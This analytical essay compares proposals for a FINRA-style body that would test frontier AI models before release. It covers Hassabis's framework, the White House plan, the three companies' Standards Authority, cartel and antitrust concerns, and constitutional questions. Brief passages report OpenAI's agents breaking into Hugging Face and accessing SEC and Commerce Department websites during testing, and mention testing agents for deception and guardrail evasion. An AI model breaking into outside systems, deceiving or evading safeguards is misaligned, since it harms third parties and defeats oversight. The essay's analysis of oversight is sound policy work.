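Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, wants the United States to copy FINRA. *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, which he published on 14 July 2026, proposes that a single national body test frontier models before release. The body would test Google DeepMind's models, so he has a stake in how strict it is. The Trump administration considered a similar plan that summer, and in September Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were working on a version without government oversight. By early December there was no public sign that any such body had opened.

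### Hassabis's framework

The body would be a public-private partnership or self-regulatory organisation under federal supervision. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers, who publish their models for anyone to use and change. Hassabis doesn't specify how many seats these members would have or who would appoint them. The industry would probably provide most of the funding, and he wants enough to hire world-class experts and pay for the computing needed for large-scale tests.

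The body would design tests of a model's abilities in hacking, biology and other dangerous fields. It would work with federal agencies and the US national laboratories on tests that concern national security. It could also test AI agents for signs of deception and attempts to get around safety guardrails. It would check for good practices too, such as watermarking AI-generated images and making a model's reasoning readable to humans.

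Developers would help design the first tests. Later the body would write its own and keep them secret, so that developers couldn't train their models to pass. It would replace outdated tests regularly, perhaps every quarter.

Developers would at first volunteer their models for testing. Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could release it in the United States. Hassabis also wants the body to be able to coordinate an industry-wide slowdown. In Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), he said it was time for a more "systematic" approach.

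### One model's path through the review

Suppose a developer finishes a model called Heron on 1 May and wants to release it on 31 May.

1. Somebody runs Heron through a set of benchmarks, and a high enough score makes it "Frontier-class". The body would choose the benchmarks and the scores. Hassabis doesn't specify who runs them, and a developer that ran its own could make Heron look weaker than it is.
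2. The developer shares Heron with the body up to 30 days before release. Since 30 days is the maximum, three days might be enough to comply. The framework doesn't require the developer to supply a version without safeguards, which CAISI, the government's existing tester, often receives.
3. The body tests Heron. There is no pass mark yet, and it isn't clear whether a model that is excellent at hacking would fail or could pass because it has strong safeguards.
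4. The body reports a result. In the voluntary stage, the developer could apparently release Heron anyway. In the compulsory stage it couldn't release a model that failed, but Hassabis doesn't specify who would make the final decision, how a developer could appeal, or what would happen if the tests weren't finished by 31 May.
5. After the release, the developer works with the body to fix critical vulnerabilities. The framework includes no power to recall Heron and doesn't specify when an updated version needs a new review.

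If the developer updated Heron every week and each version needed a 30-day review, the body would be reviewing about four versions at once. It would therefore need a rule for deciding which updates require a new review.

A review before release also comes too late to stop a model from attacking outsiders while its developer is still testing it, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face. Hassabis would encourage developers to have strong internal cybersecurity and to vet important staff. These measures make a model harder to steal, but they don't keep it inside its test environment.

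Under the proposal, nobody has the job of deciding when the tests are good enough to become compulsory. If the standards body decides, it will be judging its own work. Developers will also have helped to write the early tests, so good results on them will be weak evidence. Outside experts could instead spend a few months attacking models that passed the tests and count the dangerous abilities the body missed.

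### What developers would gain

Hassabis doesn't mention liability. Injured people could therefore sue as they do now, and a developer could offer its test results as ordinary evidence that it had been careful. The results would be of little use in the earlier example of the patient with kidney damage, because the tests focus on catastrophic risks and wouldn't show whether a chatbot gives safe advice about medicines.

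Hassabis expects developers to join partly because being known as a "Frontier Lab" would carry prestige. That prestige may attract developers while the reviews are voluntary, but once a developer can fail one, a small company might prefer to score just below the threshold.

The bigger attraction is probably a predictable process, which Anthropic and OpenAI had wanted since the government restricted their models in June. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, praised Hassabis's recommendations, as did Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, according to Claims Journal. Praising a voluntary plan committed them to little, but they praised this one even though it offered no immunity.

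### The administration's plan

On 17 July, three days after Hassabis published his framework, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped to develop. Under the plan, an independent regulator would report to the SEC, as FINRA does, and Wall Street firms and AI developers would set safety standards together.

Including Wall Street has some merit. Banks would suffer if a model helped criminals break into their systems, so they have good reason to want strict hacking tests. They have less reason to insist on strict tests for biological weapons, and the board might have no one representing the people most at risk from such weapons.

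The SEC knows how to supervise a private regulator, but its expertise is in financial markets. Claims Journal noted that it was unclear what role the SEC would play in overseeing AI companies, what tests the new regulator would use or who would fund it.

The plan then stalled. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that a draft executive order didn't win enough support inside the administration. *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李), a Chinese account of reporting by The Information, adds that the chief executives of Meta and Nvidia, Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, had publicly opposed it. The White House told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government went further.

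### The three companies' own version

The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself* reports that the three companies were discussing a standards body before 12 September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for developers to coordinate on testing and auditing. OpenAI confirmed the joint work on 15 September and said the idea came from Hassabis's proposal.

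Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they planned to go ahead without government oversight and to launch by the end of the year or early in 2027. The tentative name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. As 李 describes the plan, the authority would:

- support outside testing of models before release
- set rules for how developers report safety and security incidents
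- work out how developers should carry out the safety promises they have already made
- accredit independent auditors.

The working group hadn't decided whether the authority should test models itself. Some members thought CAISI lacked the resources to run all the tests frontier models need, but the group hadn't settled how to divide the work. Nobody had explained how the authority would punish a company that broke its rules.

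The people under consideration for senior jobs included Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under President Biden. Beth Barnes, who founded the evaluator METR, was a candidate for scientific adviser. She would bring rare expertise but would need to stay out of any decision about accrediting METR. The working group hadn't yet approached everyone on the list.

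| | Hassabis's framework | Administration's plan | Three companies' plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government supervisor | Federal, but he names no agency | SEC | None |
| Who tests models | The body, with federal agencies and national laboratories | Unclear | Undecided |
| Who has to take part | Nobody at first, then developers of all frontier models sold in the US | Unclear | Nobody by law |
| Protection from lawsuits | None mentioned | None reported | None reported |

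### The White House accord and Jay Clayton's task force

On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed a voluntary accord. The companies promised internal security controls, independent safety evaluations and board oversight. Görgen (2026) points out in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* that the accord is only "morally binding" and that no public authority receives reports from the companies or can punish them.

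The accord's most important line for a future standards body may be the one encouraging the companies to meet regularly and agree on safety standards. Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, highlights it in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*. A week before the accord, Trump had suggested that the Justice Department would watch the industry closely.

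On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new task force on AI. Its members include Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, according to ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead* (2026). Clayton supervised FINRA when he chaired the SEC. Nguyen expects him to let the six companies set up a self-regulatory body and then consider whether the government needs more power over it.

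The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which began a 120-day period for its work (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). It also agreed to commission a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity, and the control and accountability of models. The 120 days end in mid-February 2027, so the companies could open their body before the task force finishes.

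Other groups are trying to influence the result. In October, Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that developers tell the government how they use AI to build new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). This would give officials information about the period before release, which Hassabis's review mostly doesn't cover.

### The charge that it would be a cartel

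Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. In a post quoted by The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), he accepted that AI needs guardrails but asked who would write them and whose interests they would protect. Cohere competes with these companies, but Zack Kass, a former OpenAI executive, has also called their aims cartel-like (Information Age, *AI giants 'want cartel-like policy', former OpenAI exec says*, 2026).

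Supporters can reply that a government supervisor and outside board members would stop the largest developers from using the rules against their rivals. The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* argues that these safeguards would work, provided the body's members don't decide which companies the rules cover and federal officials really review its work.

This is a decent defence of Hassabis's framework but a poor one of the three companies' plan. The Standards Authority would set the benchmarks that determine which models need testing, so its founders could influence how much testing their competitors face. When Nasdaq's dealers kept their prices high, the SEC forced their association to change, but the Standards Authority would have no supervisor to do that.

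As a partial remedy, Nguyen suggests adding a separate class of members, made up of government laboratories, public-interest groups, and hospitals and banks that use frontier models. If the developers rejected their advice, these members could say so publicly or take the matter to a government official. The official would need the power to overrule the six developers, who could otherwise ignore the advice.

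### Agreeing on standards and agreeing to wait

In antitrust cases, American courts usually weigh the benefits of a shared safety standard against any harm to competition, but they are much harsher on rivals who agree to sell less. A standard for testing whether a model helps with biological weapons therefore carries fairly little legal risk, while an agreement to delay new models is much riskier, even if the reason is safety.

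Coordinated delay can still be useful. Suppose a developer needs three months to fix a serious weakness. Waiting costs it $3 billion in lost business if its rivals release on time, but only $500 million if they wait too. If it thinks the fix is worth $1 billion, it will wait only if the others do.

A developer with nothing to fix may also want its rivals to wait. If it has fallen behind, it could use the three months to catch up, and customers would keep paying for older models. The framework doesn't specify what evidence of danger would justify a slowdown, or whether a slowdown would restrict training and internal use as well as releases. A delay that applied only to releases would let developers keep building more powerful models in private.

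*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the large developers' request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse" and proposes a way to structure safety talks instead. *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) reports that Senators Banks and Schiff backed a bill in July with a narrow exemption for developers that share information about threats. Such an exemption would let one developer warn another about a jailbreak but wouldn't cover an agreed delay.

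The White House accord doesn't remove the antitrust risk either, because state attorneys general and private companies can sue even if the president asks the Justice Department not to. The best solution is for a federal agency with legal authority to decide on any delay to a release, after hearing the evidence in a process that rivals can challenge. Developers could then supply the evidence without agreeing among themselves when to release their models.

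### Small and open-weight developers

Small companies worry that they won't be able to afford testing. Hassabis would exempt every model below the frontier threshold, including those from start-ups and universities. He would treat open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, the same as closed ones.

A benchmark threshold would cover a cheap model that turned out to be dangerous, an advantage over the FRONTIER Act's thresholds, which depend on computing, revenue and spending. But it could also cover a start-up with little money. Suppose the body costs $200 million a year, and five large developers with $20 billion each in revenue share the bill with a start-up that has $100 million. Six equal shares would cost the start-up about $33 million, a third of its revenue. If they paid in proportion to revenue, it would owe about $200,000.

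The moving threshold is harder to fix. Hassabis wants the body to update the threshold as AI improves. If the score that qualifies a model as frontier rises from 70 to 85 in a year, a new model that scores 80 escapes review, although a weaker one needed review a year earlier. The exemption makes some sense for hacking, because defenders may have already used the best models to fix their software. It makes much less sense for biological weapons, since a better model doesn't make people less vulnerable to a disease just by existing. The body could keep a fixed limit for such abilities and let the rest of the threshold rise.

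Open-weight models also need different treatment. A developer can add a filter to its own chatbot after a jailbreak, but it can't recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded, and users can remove the safeguards. A fair test would therefore examine an open-weight model with its safeguards removed, which would make the test harder to pass. Open-source developers would probably regard this as discrimination, but the different treatment follows from how people can use the model.

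李 says that Meta and many open-source developers probably wouldn't be in the Standards Authority's first round of assessments, but its rules could cover them later if their models became capable enough. They might then face standards that their competitors had already written. Giving them seats from the start, as Hassabis proposes for his board, would be an easy way to answer this objection.

A foreign developer may not ask for a seat. Hassabis says the framework could apply to models from any country. But the US government would struggle to stop Americans from downloading an untested Chinese open-weight model. It could more easily stop large American companies from selling access to the model.

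### Secrecy and espionage

A body that tests every frontier model would be an obvious target for spies. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Elham Tabassi (formerly chief AI adviser at the standards institute NIST) and digital policy researcher Kat Duffy point out that FINRA's examinations of brokers have never produced findings with national security value, whereas tests of frontier models soon would. One example would be a report showing how a model could disable a power grid.

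The SEC may not be the safest place to send such reports. Görgen notes that in September OpenAI confirmed that its agents had accessed the SEC's and the Commerce Department's websites earlier in the year.

The danger is manageable if testers use models on the developers' own computers and never hold copies. A spy who broke into the standards body would then get test results, not the models. National laboratories could keep the most sensitive results, and Nguyen says one of them, Sandia, could help the body decide what to test.

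Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy also warn that a body that worked mostly in secret could become a branch of the intelligence services without their usual protections. To inform customers without helping criminals much, the body could publish that a model had failed a hacking test, and how serious the failure was, without describing the attack.

### Foreign governments' distrust

Hassabis hopes an American body would become the starting point for international standards. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy doubt that allies in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo will readily accept one that American companies pay for. According to Stan, the EU and 21 countries asked in September for international oversight of frontier AI.

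Indian officials and experts have similar concerns. Sudeep Shrivastava, chief operating officer of the government's IndiaAI Mission, wants wider consultation on safety rules, according to Business Standard's *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks* (2026). In the same article, Mayank Vatsa, a professor at IIT Jodhpur, warns that India lacks its own benchmarks, which would make American test results harder to check. In Deccan Chronicle's *India Should Build Own AI Safety Framework, Not Copy US Pact* (2026), experts recommend rules for India's own problems, including deepfakes.

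Kevin Frazier, of the University of Texas School of Law, argues in an abstract on Legal Theory Blog that other countries might trust an independent body more than one run by the US government. This is plausible, especially after the White House briefly asked developers to withhold new models from Britain's AI Security Institute. But independence from the US government won't reassure a government that is equally suspicious of Google.

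Nguyen suggests giving the British institute and other allies a forum to comment on the standards. Letting them repeat some of the tests would be more convincing. If British testers found the same abilities in a model as the American body did, other governments would have less reason to suspect that the developers or the White House had influenced the result.

### Separating the standards from the companies' money

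Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy ask five questions about the proposed body, which cover its independence, national security, its legitimacy, its access to models and experts, and whether anyone can measure safety well enough. They think a FINRA-style design could be reasonable, but that these details will decide whether it works.

They worry that even a board with a majority of outsiders can lose its independence over time as its public members acquire conflicts of interest. They also object that developers now decide what testers may see for each release, under confidentiality agreements. Hassabis's voluntary stage would leave this largely unchanged. Finally, they warn that models quickly become too good for existing benchmarks, that test results often omit how uncertain they are, and that a single test can't certify a system that keeps changing.

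Their main recommendation is to separate three jobs that Hassabis would largely give to one body:

- Specifications, which define what "safe" and "tested" mean. No money from AI companies should pay for these.
- Infrastructure, meaning the shared tools that testers use. AI companies could fund this through an engineering organisation such as MLCommons.
- Evaluation, which means applying the specifications to a particular model.

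Fifty experts at $400,000 each would cost $20 million a year, so a government or a few foundations could probably afford to pay for the specifications, while the industry paid for the far more expensive computing. Under Hassabis's framework, by contrast, the industry could also pay the people who decide what counts as a pass.

The separation wouldn't remove all of the industry's influence. Developers could pay for excellent hacking tests and neglect tests for deception, leaving a good standard for deception with no practical way to apply it. To prevent this, the people who write the specifications should also decide which tools the industry funds.

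They also think the public won't trust a body that tests only for the risks that companies and security agencies fear and ignores jobs, privacy and inequality. They are probably right, but a body with 30 days to examine a model can't also investigate the model's effect on employment. Other regulators could handle those questions, and the body could be open about the limits of its tests.

### Would the body be constitutional?

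In *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI*, a post for the Cato Institute, Frazier (2026) argues that the legal danger comes from the body's power to keep a company out of the market, which he compares to FINRA's power to expel a broker. An AI body could have similar power if federal law required developers to get its certificate before releasing a model. It could then stop a developer from selling a product that had taken years and billions of dollars to build.

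Frazier accepts that the government has too little AI expertise and often moves too slowly, and he calls the argument for delegating substantial authority to private experts "serious". But he thinks advocates may underestimate the constitutional barriers and the ways self-regulation has failed before.

The constitutional objection hardly affects the voluntary stage of Hassabis's framework, because a developer could ignore the body and release its model, but it becomes serious once passing the tests is compulsory. The Washington Examiner article makes the same distinction and notes that Congress didn't generally require brokers to join a self-regulatory body until 1983. AI developers could also start with voluntary membership, although the move to compulsory membership may not be able to wait decades.

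Once the tests are compulsory, it would be safest for a federal agency to make the final decision on Heron, but the agency would have to act quickly. If Heron would bring in $10 million a day, a 60-day review after the tests would delay about $600 million in revenue. The agency could reduce the delay by having its own experts follow the tests from the first day, but it would have to employ people who understand the tests.

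The three companies' version avoids most of the constitutional problem because it has no government power to misuse. But it is more exposed to antitrust suits, since no agency would approve its decisions. Real government control would help with both problems, so the task force has good reason to prefer something closer to Hassabis's original plan.
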